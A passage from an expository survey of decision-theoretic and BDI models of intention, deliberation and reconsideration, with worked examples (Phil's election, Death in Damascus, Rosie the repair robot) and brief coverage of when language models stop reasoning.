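These conditions are very strong, as Rao and Georgeff acknowledge, and they cause problems with the side effects of what an agent intends. Their 1995 paper describes a weaker condition, weak realism, which requires only that an agent not believe its goal is bound to fail. They doubt that any one set of conditions is right for all agents.

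### Phil's intentions under two rules

The agent deliberates by working backwards from the ends of the tree. The value of an end point is its payoff, and the value of a choice is the value of its best branch. The value of a chance event depends on the rule the agent uses, and Rao and Georgeff work through two rules.

Maximin values a chance event at its worst outcome. Standing for the Senate is then worth 100, so Phil prefers the House at every point where he has to choose. Standing for the House without a poll and taking the poll before standing for the House are both worth 200. Phil has an unconditional intention to stand for the House, because he does so on every path in every intention world.

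Maximising expected value averages the outcomes instead. If Phil's probability of winning is p, standing for the Senate is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 200p. This is more than 200 exactly when p is above 0.5.

| What Phil has learned | Probability of winning | Expected value of the Senate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no poll) | 0.40 | 180 | House |
| The poll said yes | 0.57 | 214 | Senate |
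| The poll said no | 0.28 | 155 | House |

He can expect at most 200 without a poll and 0.42 × 214.3 + 0.58 × 200 = 206 with one. So he intends to take the poll, and he also has conditional intentions to stand for the Senate if the result is yes and for the House if it is no.

Pruning has to keep the same choice in all the worlds Phil can't yet tell apart. Keeping the Senate branch in the worlds where he would win and the House branch in the others would be worth 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240, but he could follow that plan only if he knew which world he was in. Because his choice can't depend on what he doesn't know, one of his four intention worlds contains a path on which the poll result is yes, he stands for the Senate and he loses. He wins in some of these worlds and loses in others, so even if the poll result is yes, he intends, in the model's sense, to stand but not to win. This result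 is defensible because he doesn't control whether he wins, though most candidates would say that they intend to win.

Rao and Georgeff conclude that maximin in general produces unconditional intentions, because it follows only the worst branch at each chance event. This holds for Phil, but elsewhere it can depend on a questionable definition. Suppose that a yes in the poll guaranteed victory. Taking the poll would still be worth 200 under maximin, because the result might be no. The procedure would return the plan "poll, then House", which is unconditional only because the procedure discards the better branch, the one where the poll returns a yes. Yet an agent who applied maximin again after a yes would choose the Senate and a certain 300.

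### What the theorem proves

Rao and Georgeff's main result, Theorem 1, links the tree to the worlds. Suppose that a deliberation procedure d, applied to a decision tree, selects the plan a as one of the best. Then in the possible-worlds model built from that tree, the following formula is true:

INTEND_d(OPTIONAL(◇done(a)))

In words, the agent intends, relative to procedure d, that it be an option to carry out a. The proof depends on the facts that any decision tree can be converted into a possible-worlds model with the same information, and that pruning the worlds gives the same answer as calculating on the tree. An agent could therefore decide using a tree, then switch to possible worlds to reason about how the resulting intention fits with its other attitudes.

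The formula needs care when a plan contains a test. One of Phil's best plans is "poll, check for a yes, then stand for the Senate". In worlds where the poll result would be no, he can't complete this plan on any path, so the formula read literally is false there. It has to mean that he stands for the Senate *if* the result is yes, which is how Rao and Georgeff write his intentions when they discuss the example.

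The word OPTIONAL also weakens the conclusion. When Phil uses maximin, the theorem applies to both of the tied plans. Both remain open in his intention worlds, so he has no settled intention about whether to take the poll. Rao and Georgeff's construction has no step like the traveller's choice between two equally good trains. Intentions in their model only reproduce the result of the calculation, including any ties. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) ask more generally whether decision theory can adequately account for people's capacity to settle on plans in advance.

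The theorem also takes the tree as given, including its options, probabilities and payoffs. In Phil's tree, for instance, the poll is free. With the credences above, it raises his expected payoff by only 6, so if it cost 10, he would do better to skip it and stand for the House, and he would no longer have any conditional intentions.

Rao and Georgeff suggest that such a tree might come from earlier intentions. Phil may already intend to become rich and famous, and means-end reasoning could then produce the options of a poll, a House race and a Senate race. Earlier intentions can also remove options. If Phil had already committed to standing for the Senate, his tree would have no House branch, the poll would be useless, and his expected payoff would be 180 instead of 206. These remarks follow Bratman's view that intentions both pose problems for deliberation and limit the options it considers,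 but the theorem covers neither process.

In the 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe intentions in more practical terms, as a stored record of the latest choice, so the agent doesn't have to recalculate whenever something changes. They also simplify the model by dropping probabilities and payoffs, so that a proposition is either believed or not, desired or not, and intended or not. This is useful when nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the simplified logic can no longer express the comparison that leads Phil to choose the Senate after a yes and the House after a no.

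### Plans and optimal policies

A policy for an MDP would specify an action for each poll result. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) examines how such policies relate to the plans of a BDI agent. They treat an intention as a state that the agent has committed to reaching, and a plan as a fixed sequence of actions for reaching it.

A plan can be extracted from a policy by following the policy's actions from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, and stopping at the best state nearby. A set of plans can also be turned into a policy by using the plans' actions for the states along their paths and "do nothing" for all other states, though the resulting policy is usually poor.

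In Phil's case, a fixed sequence loses all the value of the poll. The more likely result is a no, with probability 0.58, so the extracted plan is to take the poll and then stand for the House. That plan is worth 200, the same as taking no poll. The poll adds value only when the result is a yes, which the plan leaves out, so Phil would benefit from the poll only if a yes made him reconsider.

Simari and Parsons prove that a BDI agent's plans agree with the optimal policy if its deliberation and means-end reasoning both maximise expected utility and ties are broken in the same way. This condition assumes most of what one would want to explain. They point out that a standard BDI agent chooses an intention before looking for a plan, so it has to pick the best intention before considering how likely success is or what it would have to give up to succeed. If Phil chose the outcome with the highest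 payoff, he would aim to win a Senate seat and discover only later that the means to it have an expected value of 180.

### Expected utility in logics of action

Later logicians combined belief and expected utility with a more explicit account of action. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses stit logic, short for "sees to it that", which also has branching time. A history is one complete path through the tree of moments, and each history has a utility. The actions available to the agent at a moment divide the possible histories into groups, and choosing an action limits the future to one group. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in that group.

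The logic defines an obligation relative to an agent's beliefs. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ results from every action that maximises expected utility according to the agent's probabilities. When two actions tie for best, the agent ought only to bring about the results they share, just as Phil's tied maximin plans commit him only to standing for the House.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate this with a case based on the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has had an empty stomach for at least eight hours. The patient ate a full meal one hour before admission, but the chart is wrong and the anaesthetist doesn't know. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Based on the actual outcomes, she should have withheld it, but based on what she believed, she should have given it. The logic can express both judgements, which helps explain why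 she may not be to blame even though she caused the death.

In this logic, to believe something fully is to give it probability 1. If the anaesthetist fully believes that the chart is right, she gives probability 0 to its being wrong. If she later finds out that it was wrong, the usual definition of conditional probability would require her to divide by zero. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities, so that she can revise her beliefs.

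Their logic has no operator for intention. It can represent what the anaesthetist believes, does and ought to do, but it can't distinguish a doctor who has decided in advance to give the anaesthetic from one who has the same beliefs but is still undecided.

### Generating goals in BOID*

All these models take payoffs or utilities as inputs. Another line of work concerns where an agent's goals come from. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires, and gave agents different ways of resolving conflicts among the four. For example, a selfish agent puts its desires ahead of its obligations, and a social agent does the opposite. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, argue that the original design reasons in the wrong direction because it derives goals from observed facts, whereas an autonomous agent often starts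 from something it wants to bring about.

The revised architecture uses forward rules, of the form "if this is so, then normally that", and backward rules, of the form "in order to achieve this, do that". Suppose an agent wants to have dinner. To have dinner it needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket. The agent reasons backwards along this chain until it reaches something it can do now, and forms the simple intention to go to the supermarket. It also forms two conditional intentions, to buy pasta if it goes to the supermarket and to have dinner if it buys pasta. When it acts, it follows these intentions forwards.

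The separation also prevents a form of wishful thinking. An agent wants decaf coffee and believes it can have some only if decaf is available. If both of these are forward rules, the agent can start from its desire and conclude that decaf is available. In BOID*, the second rule works backwards and states only what the desire requires. The agent forms the intention to have decaf if it is available. If it firmly believes that there is none, it forms a negative intention not to have decaf. (Pandžić and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether an intention counts as truly conditional when its condition is only something that makes the act possible.)

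Phil's intention to stand for the Senate if the poll result is yes has a different kind of condition. He could still stand after a no, but it wouldn't be worth the risk. BOID* contains no probabilities or payoffs, so it can't be used to show that a yes makes the Senate the better choice.

When goals conflict, BOID* relies on a ranking. In one example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original architecture could rank the obligation to help above the one to meet the friend, but it included no reason for that ranking. In BOID*, the agent reasons back from two purposes, saving a life and keeping its promises. Saving a life has a higher priority, so the agent forms an intention to help the child, which overrides its earlier intention to go to lunch. This explains why helping comes first, but the designer still has to supply the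 two purposes and their order.

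## Deliberation as a process that takes time

Phil can work through his decision tree once and stop, because nothing he concludes along the way changes the probabilities in it. But if an agent's leaning towards an act is evidence about the situation it will face, each calculation changes the inputs to the next, and the agent has to calculate again. Even when the probabilities don't change, thinking takes time, so the agent needs a way to tell when it has thought enough.

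### Skyrms's dynamics

The standard example of the first difficulty is Death in Damascus, described earlier, in which Death waits for a man in the city where it has predicted he will be. The man is in Damascus and could ride to Aleppo. He can't change the prediction, but his leaning toward staying or going is evidence about what Death predicted.

Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of reasoning in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His agent has a credence for each act it might perform, and he calls these credences together a state of indecision. Pacuit (2012) sets out the steps in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*. The agent computes the expected utility of every act. It then averages these utilities, weighting each by its credence that it will perform that act. The average is the value of the "status quo", which is what the agent currently expects to get from the decision. Next it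 moves some credence towards the acts that are better than this average, revises its beliefs about the world to match, and starts again. When a round changes nothing, the agent has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

Skyrms considered several rules for moving the credence. One comes from a construction John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let the covetability of an act be the amount by which it beats the status quo (SQ), or zero if it doesn't:

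cov(A) = max(EU(A) − EU(SQ), 0)

The new credence in A is then

p′(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov)

where the sum runs over all the acts. The constant k is an index of caution, and the higher it is, the more slowly the agent changes its mind.

Suppose escaping has utility 10 and dying has utility 0, and the man's credence that Death will be in a city always equals his credence that he will go there himself. He starts with credence 0.8 in Damascus. Going to Damascus is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and going to Aleppo is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, so Aleppo has a covetability of 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 and Damascus has a covetability of 0. With k = 10, his credence in Damascus falls to (10 × 0.8) / (10 + 4.8), or about 0.54.

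| Round | Credence in going to Damascus | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 4.59 | 5.41 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 4.82 | 5.18 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 4.92 | 5.08 | 5.00 |

After the first round, each step roughly halves the distance to 0.5, where the two cities are worth the same and he has no reason to move further. A less cautious man might never get there. With k = 1, the credence goes from 0.80 to 0.14, then to 0.88 and 0.11, and ends up swinging between about 0.11 and 0.89 forever. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that rules that work in separate steps can oscillate like this, but can be made to converge if the agent's adjustments shrink over time.

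Rules that "seek the good" take different paths but have the same equilibria. Such a rule raises the credence of an act only when that act is better than the status quo, and it raises the total credence of all such acts. Pacuit also reports that at least one equilibrium exists whenever the agent's beliefs about the world vary continuously with its credences about its acts.

The starting point can matter a great deal. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) describes a game in which the first player can either take 0.6 for certain or play on by choosing left or right. If she plays on, the second player also chooses left or right, without seeing which she picked. She gets 1 if both choose left and 0.2 if both choose right. The second player does best by matching her choice. If both start with equal credence in all their acts, the first player expects 0.5 from playing on, whichever side she picks,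 and the second player has no reason to favour either side. The first player therefore drifts towards the safe 0.6.

Harper thinks the first player should do better. Choosing right makes no sense for her, since a second player who expected it would respond in a way that leaves her with only 0.2. If she passes up the 0.6, the second player should therefore infer that she chose left and match her, which gives her 1. Skyrms's dynamics would reach this solution from other starting credences, but they include no test of whether the starting credences are reasonable.

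### What an equilibrium leaves open

At equilibrium the man in Damascus has credence 0.5 in each city, and the two cities are equally good according to the model. He still has to go to one of them, and the model doesn't determine which.

The credences are not a recommendation. Suppose the journey to Aleppo is unpleasant, so that staying in Damascus is worth 1 more whether he lives or dies. The equilibrium credence in Damascus is now 0.55, but he is indifferent between the cities at that point, since both are worth 5.5. The higher credence only means that Death is a little more likely to be in Damascus, which cancels the advantage of not travelling.

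Causal decision theorists disagree about whether an agent has to reach equilibrium before it acts. The dispute grew out of a 2007 example by Andy Egan. Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him has utility 10, missing has −10, and not shooting has 0. She is a good shot, but she knows about a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. At first she doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit. Causal decision theory therefore favours shooting. Egan thought shooting was plainly irrational, since most people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

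Armendt replies that Egan has taken advice that fits Mary's first beliefs and applied it to her later ones. Leaning towards shooting gives her evidence of the lesion, so the theory then recommends holding back, but once she leans towards holding back, it recommends shooting again. Each recommendation is correct for the beliefs she has then, and if she runs out of time she should follow the latest one. On this view, if the man in Damascus has to leave after the first round in the table, he should go to Aleppo, because at that point it is worth 5.41, against 4.59 for the alternative.

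Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce hold that a rational agent must be in equilibrium when it decides. Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free information it can get, and that each round of deliberation supplies some until the process settles. On both views, the man should not act on his verdict at 5.41 against 4.59. He should keep deliberating until the cities tie, and then break the tie.

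As Armendt says, the two views largely agree about agents that have enough time to deliberate. They differ about interrupted agents, and here he seems to be right, because an agent that must act now can act only on its present beliefs. A drawback of his position is that whichever city the man sets out for, he will soon have reason to wish he had chosen the other. Armendt accepts this because neither city would have spared the man that regret. He adds that an agent that recognises this kind of problem knows deliberation would end in a tie, so it can skip the rounds of deliberation and just pick.

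If someone can predict how an undecided agent will pick, the decision problem may have no equilibrium. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, supposes that Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve itself. Skyrms's model values being evenly undecided at 5, the average of the two acts. But a man who stays undecided is now certain to die, so the true value is 0. While undecided, he has no idea where Death is waiting, so deciding outright on either city looks worth 5. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is each decision, because once he has made it the other city looks better.

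Schwarz makes the problem harder by supposing that Death foresees outright decisions only 60% of the time but is never wrong about how indecision ends. Deciding then gives the man a 40% chance of living, and remaining undecided gives him none. Schwarz is tempted to say, but isn't sure, that the man should simply decide, even though the man will then think the other city offered a 60% chance of living. One could avoid the difficulty by treating the final credences as mere beliefs about what the man will do, with no special mental state that later turns into an act. Schwarz resists this because he wants decision theory to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions have to result in behaviour.

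### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Skyrms's model requires agents to have credences about their own acts. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have them, or at least that it should. The same worry arose earlier about Jeffrey's formula, because it requires each act to have a positive probability.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's credences about which act it will choose play no role in its choice. The agent chooses the act it likes best, which depends on what it thinks each act would lead to and how much it likes those results. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument from betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and somebody offers her a bet that pays £10 if she orders red. She can guarantee a win, so she should be willing to pay up to £10 for the bet. If her credence is the rate at which she would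 bet, she must be certain that she will order red. White wine is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to deliberate about. The same would happen in every choice, and principles of rational choice would never rule out any option.

Levi grants that the argument depends on equating credence with betting rates. An agent could have credences about its acts that don't guide its bets, but he thinks such credences would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

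Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the equation of confidence with betting odds. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would be much less confident, because worrying about it would keep him awake. The bet changes the confidence it is supposed to measure, and so do bets on one's own choices. He also finds a gap in a later step of Levi's reasoning. The diner may be certain that she will choose the better wine and still need time to work out which one it is. Until she has done so, she could choose either wine, as far as she knows.

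Banning credences about one's own choice during deliberation has odd consequences too. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. His credence would also have to vanish when he starts deliberating and reappear when he stops, with no new evidence to explain either change.

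Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, suggest that deliberation suspends an agent's credences about its own acts, just as thinking through new evidence can suspend other credences. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she discovered new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it through. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't yet have another. Liu and Price allow that one could equally say she still has her old credence, marked as under review. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that much of the dispute over whether agents have credences about their present acts is about words. In Frank Ramsey's theory, an agent's choices among bets reveal its credences, but a bet on a present choice only adds a prize to one of the options, so the theory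 has no room for credences about present acts. Joyce, who says that agents do have such credences, counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions.

Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, which Liu and Price regard as the most important truth in Levi's position. Skyrms's dynamics are partly consistent with this. A man whose habits give him a credence of 0.8 that he will go to Damascus and one who starts at 0.1 both finish at 0.5. But if Death arrives before they finish deliberating, or if they are playing Harper's game, their initial credences can affect what they do.

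The verbal diagnosis leaves one substantive objection to Spohn unanswered. In causal decision theory, the value of going to Aleppo depends on the man's credence that Death will be there, and this credence changes with how likely he thinks he is to go. The number attached to his act therefore affects the value of going, whether or not it counts as a belief. Spohn's claim is correct in Phil's election, where leaning towards the Senate reveals nothing about the voters.

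### The cost of thinking

A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good supports Joyce's demand that an agent use all its free information. Good showed that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses. Whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done otherwise, and it will do something else only if that act now has a higher expected utility. Choosing later is therefore at least as good, averaged over everything the agent might learn, as choosing now, and it is strictly better if some result would lead the agent to a better act. Phil's free poll was worth 6 to him because a yes would have moved him from the House to the Senate.

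The theorem holds only if the agent expects to update its credences properly and finding out does not itself make things worse. (By Jeffrey's formula, a player of Newcomb's problem may even pay to avoid looking in the box.) Schwarz gives a case where the second condition fails. Death's sister is watching the man in Damascus and will strike him down if he ends up unsure where he is going. Further thought would leave him unsure, so he does better to choose a city early.

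The more ordinary exception is that thinking uses time and other resources. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) defends Joyce's requirement as a suitable idealisation for comparing decision theories, but accepts that real deliberation always uses such resources. Armendt states the natural test, on which an agent continues deliberating only if the expected utility of doing so is at least that of acting now.

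Applying the test to thought is awkward, because standard Bayesian agents already know every logical consequence of what they believe and so can't learn anything by thinking. In a passage Harper quotes, Skyrms observes that the new information in deliberation comes from computation rather than perception, and he uses Good's term "dynamic probability" for credences that change this way. For example, a chess player may revise her estimate of a move as she looks further ahead, even though the board hasn't changed.

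In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own value. This value is the expected utility of the act the agent would choose after the computation, minus the expected utility of the act that looks best now, minus the utility lost to the time the computation takes. They applied this to game-playing programs, which must decide which positions to examine and when to stop and move.

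Suppose a traveller can take a direct train, which she values at 10, or go by coach and ferry. She has all the timetables but hasn't worked out the connections, and for now she values the second route at 8. She thinks there is a 1/4 chance that working them out would show the route to be worth 14, and a 3/4 chance that it would show it to be worth 6. She would switch in the first case and take the train in the second. Her expected utility is 1/4 × 14 + 3/4 × 10 = 11 if she does the computation, against 10 if she doesn't. If the time it takes lowers her utility by 0.4, the computation has a net value of 0.6 and she should do it.

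If the route could only turn out to be worth 9 or 7, working out the connections would be pointless however little time it took, because she would take the train whatever she learned. Harper found a similar waste in Skyrms's own dynamics. In one game, a player's opponent has settled on backing down, so defying him is worth 1 and complying is worth 0.5. Under another of Skyrms's rules, her credence in defying still rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, and reaches just 0.995 after eight rounds. She learns nothing new about her opponent in any of those rounds, so she ought to defy him at once.

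Calculating the value of a computation exactly can take longer than the computation itself, so Russell and Wefald used approximations. One was to assume that the agent will act immediately after its next step of thinking, which can make the agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose the traveller's inquiry has two steps, each equally likely to raise or lower her estimate of the coach route by 1.5. After one step the estimate is 9.5 or 6.5, and neither beats the train, so the first step seems worthless. After two steps there is a 1/4 chance that the estimate has reached 11, so the two steps together are worth 0.25, not counting the time they take.

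### The regress, and stopping rules that models learn

The traveller takes time to decide whether to work out the connections, and would take more time to decide whether that question is worth asking. If she had to calculate the value of thinking before doing any of it, she would never start.

An agent can follow a rule about when to stop thinking without having calculated that the rule is a good one, as long as somebody or something has fitted the rule to the problems the agent meets. This avoids the regress, which arises only if the agent must justify each level of thinking before beginning it. In the tiger problem, the agent can follow its best policy just by counting reports, because the designer did the hard calculation in advance. The same can be done for steps of thought. The calculation is still necessary, but the agent doesn't have to do it in the middle of a decision.

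Training, instead of a designer, can determine when deliberation stops. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer and end it with a special marker. Placing the marker is a stopping decision, and models often make it badly. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen et al., 2024) gives an example in which a reasoning model went through 13 solutions to the sum in the title.

De Sabbata and colleagues applied Russell and Wefald's idea directly in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). They scored each passage of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability for the correct answer, minus a penalty for length, then trained the model on its best-scoring passages. Across three models, this produced 20% to 37% less text than standard methods, with similar performance. Because the score depends on the correct answer, it can be computed only in training.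 On new questions, the model relies on a learned tendency to stop instead of computing the value of continuing, and how well that works depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones.

It is also a mistake to stop deliberating too early. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by suppressing the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. Repeating this eventually stopped helping, and doing it too often could trap the model in loops.

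In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's internal activations. They trained a small classifier on these activations to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Ending the reasoning when the predicted probability was high enough cut the text by 24% without reducing accuracy. But the probability that an answer is right doesn't measure the value of further thinking. If a problem is too hard for the model, its answer will probably be wrong and more reasoning won't improve it, so by Russell and Wefald's test the model should stop there too.

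## How intentions are carried out, kept and revised

An agent may decide what to do hours or months before it can act. Meanwhile, it has to prepare, fit other activities around its decision, and judge whether anything it learns is a reason to change its mind.

### What an intention does before the agent acts

Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who, having decided to attend a meeting, no longer weighs everything she could do with her afternoon. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss the meeting, and plans the rest of the day on the assumption that she will attend.

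Once an agent intends an end, she has to use means-end reasoning to work out how to achieve it. She can leave the means open at first, and often should, since details she fixes early may turn out to be useless. But she has to settle the means by the time she needs to act on them. Bratman calls a plan that breaks this requirement means-end incoherent.

The intention also rules out conflicting options, and the more detailed it is, the more options it rules out. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash. She can still plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay, because she might use a credit card.

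Bratman argues that agents with limited time need intentions for both purposes. Suppose an agent has ten yes-or-no choices to make this week, and each affects how good the others are. It has 1,024 combinations to compare. If it has already settled four of the choices, only 64 remain, but the best combination may be among the 960 it no longer considers.

Checking options for conflicts with the agent's plans saves time only if it is faster than weighing them. Bratman and colleagues therefore propose a "compatibility filter" that takes little computation. It might reject options that overlap in time and place with an intended action. Such a filter will make mistakes, but it can still be worth having if it is fast. They call it leaky if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and clogged if it blocks options that don't.

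### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Intentions can do this work only if the agent keeps them for a while. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made persistence part of the definition of intention. Meyer and colleagues present a simplified version of it in three steps. An agent has an achievement goal that φ if it prefers that φ be true at some time and believes that φ is not true yet. The goal is persistent if the agent will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be. The agent intends φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that it will bring φ about by an action of its own. In symbols:

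AGoal φ = Pref(Fφ) ∧ Bel(¬φ)

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ [AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ)]

Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel(F ∃α Happ_α φ)

Here F means "at some time", G means "at all times from now on" and U means "until". Happ_α φ means that the agent does α and φ is true afterwards.

The definition suits the man who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring and gives up only if he learns that he can't go. It is too strict for a student who comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall, but gives up the plan when another student arrives and opens the door. He hasn't climbed the wall and still could. Cohen and Levesque's original definition allows for this by letting an agent drop a goal if some further condition holds, such as the door being open. But they don't specify the condition, and if any condition will do, almost any goal counts as persistent.

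The definition also makes a present intention depend on the future. Suppose a man decides on Monday to go to Paris and loses interest on Tuesday. Without the escape clause, the definition implies that on Monday he had no such intention, even if he had already bought a ticket. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic called KARO that avoids this. It records commitments in an agenda, and an agent can't remove an action from the agenda while it knows that the action is possible and would achieve one of its goals. Whether that condition holds depends only on the agent's present state.

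Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin had a different worry, about goals that an agent can never know it has achieved. A general sends a message and believes that he will never find out whether it arrived. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can still have the goal that it arrive, but he will never be able to drop that goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin therefore require the agent to want to *believe* that φ. This seems to go too far, since people do intend results they can never confirm, such as leaving money to a grandchild in a will.

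Other critics disagreed about how much the agent must do itself. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier pointed out that in cooperative situations the agent may only need to prompt somebody else to act, as when a traveller asks a colleague to book the hotel. They also discussed a stronger definition, which commits an agent to every action it believes would achieve its goal. Under this definition, the Paris traveller could be committed to stealing a car if the trains are on strike.

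Rao and Georgeff left persistence out of the meaning of intention and treated it as something that varies between agents. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent can drop it when it no longer has the goal.

All three types of agent need protection against a mistake known as the Little Nell problem. Nell is in mortal danger, and a rescuer intends to save her. He is confident in his plan, so he believes that she will be safe. He concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and drops the intention. In Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds, he believes only that there is a path on which she is safe, which gives none of the three types a reason to drop the intention.

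### One cycle of a BDI program

A program needs a way to store an intention and carry it out a step at a time. *Decision-Making In An Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) described how the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) combines pursuing goals with reacting quickly to unexpected events. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, a small programming language that captures the main ideas of PRS.

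An AgentSpeak program contains a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a context that must be true for the plan to apply, and a body that lists steps. Suppose the library for Rosie, Bratman and colleagues' fictional robot who repairs computer equipment, has two plans for fixing a blank display. One applies if she has a spare picture tube, and its steps are to go to the terminal, replace the tube and test the display. The other applies if she believes the contrast is turned off, and its steps are to go to the terminal and turn up the contrast.

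At the start of a cycle, the interpreter updates Rosie's beliefs from her sensors and messages. Changes in beliefs and new goals go into a list of events. The interpreter takes one event, such as a new goal to fix the display on terminal 4. It finds the plans with a matching trigger, keeps those whose context is true according to her beliefs, and selects one. Rosie has a spare tube and no belief about the contrast, so only the first plan applies. The interpreter puts it in a new intention, which is a stack of partly completed plans. It then picks one intention and executes one step of the plan on top.

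| Cycle | Event | Intention stack, top plan first | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: fix the display | Replace tube | "Go to terminal 4", which creates a subgoal |
| 2 | Subgoal: go to terminal 4 | Take corridor B; replace tube | Enter corridor B |
| 3 | None | Take corridor B; replace tube | Roll to the terminal, which completes the top plan |
| 4 | None | Replace tube | Remove the old tube |

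The stack reproduces one of Bratman's roles for intentions quite closely. Rosie commits to replacing the tube before she has a route, and the commitment later makes her look for one. But her means-end reasoning is very simple, because she only looks up plans in a library that a programmer wrote in advance. The basic interpreter also has no compatibility filter. If Rosie gets two repair jobs at opposite ends of the building, the interpreter creates two stacks and may execute steps from each in turn, sending her back and forth along the corridor.

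The program also does not keep goals in Cohen and Levesque's sense. If Rosie's plan had no test at the end, the interpreter would remove the intention once she had fitted the new tube, even if she could see that the display was still blank.

AgentSpeak has no probabilities or utilities. Rosie either has a belief or lacks it, and a common default is to select the first applicable plan in the program. AgentSpeak doesn't specify how the interpreter selects events, plans and intentions, so a programmer could make it select the plan with the greatest expected utility instead. Suppose a working display adds 10 to utility. Replacing the tube subtracts 4 and works with probability 0.95, and tightening a cable subtracts 1 and works with probability 0.6. The expected utility is then 5.5 for replacing the tube and 5 for tightening the cable.

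In this case, ranking the plans separately gives the wrong answer. If Rosie tightens the cable first and replaces the tube only if that fails, her expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 7.2, assuming that replacing the tube is just as likely to work after tightening the cable has failed. The reverse order gives only 5.75. An interpreter that can try another plan after a failure should value each plan together with what the interpreter might do next, as the value formula for a POMDP does.

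### When to reconsider

Rosie brought a new tube because she assumed the old one had burned out. Suppose she arrives and finds that somebody has turned down the contrast. Turning it up conflicts with her intention to replace the tube, so a compatibility filter would reject that option. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, which sends some conflicting options to deliberation anyway.

They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such a case and bold when it doesn't. Caution is worthwhile here because Rosie can turn a knob instead of using up a new tube. It isn't worthwhile if she finds that she could repair the old tube, but spends so long comparing repair with replacement that the lost time outweighs the small benefit of the better choice. In another scenario, Rosie ignores a slightly better spare tube beside the terminal. Her boldness is worthwhile if comparing the tubes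 would have delayed her other jobs, but not if it would have taken only a moment.

No override can get every case right. If one triggered exactly when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie might as well adopt the new option whenever it triggered, without deliberating. A designer can only choose whether Rosie more often reconsiders needlessly or misses a worthwhile change.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulated world in which researchers could measure this trade-off. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes appear. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out the rules they used. The robot reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by over v points. When it deliberates, it can use a better estimate, which divides a hole's points by the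 robot's distance from it plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed. With invented numbers for holes that need one tile each:

| Hole | Points | Robot to hole | Hole to tile | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 60 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 3.2 |
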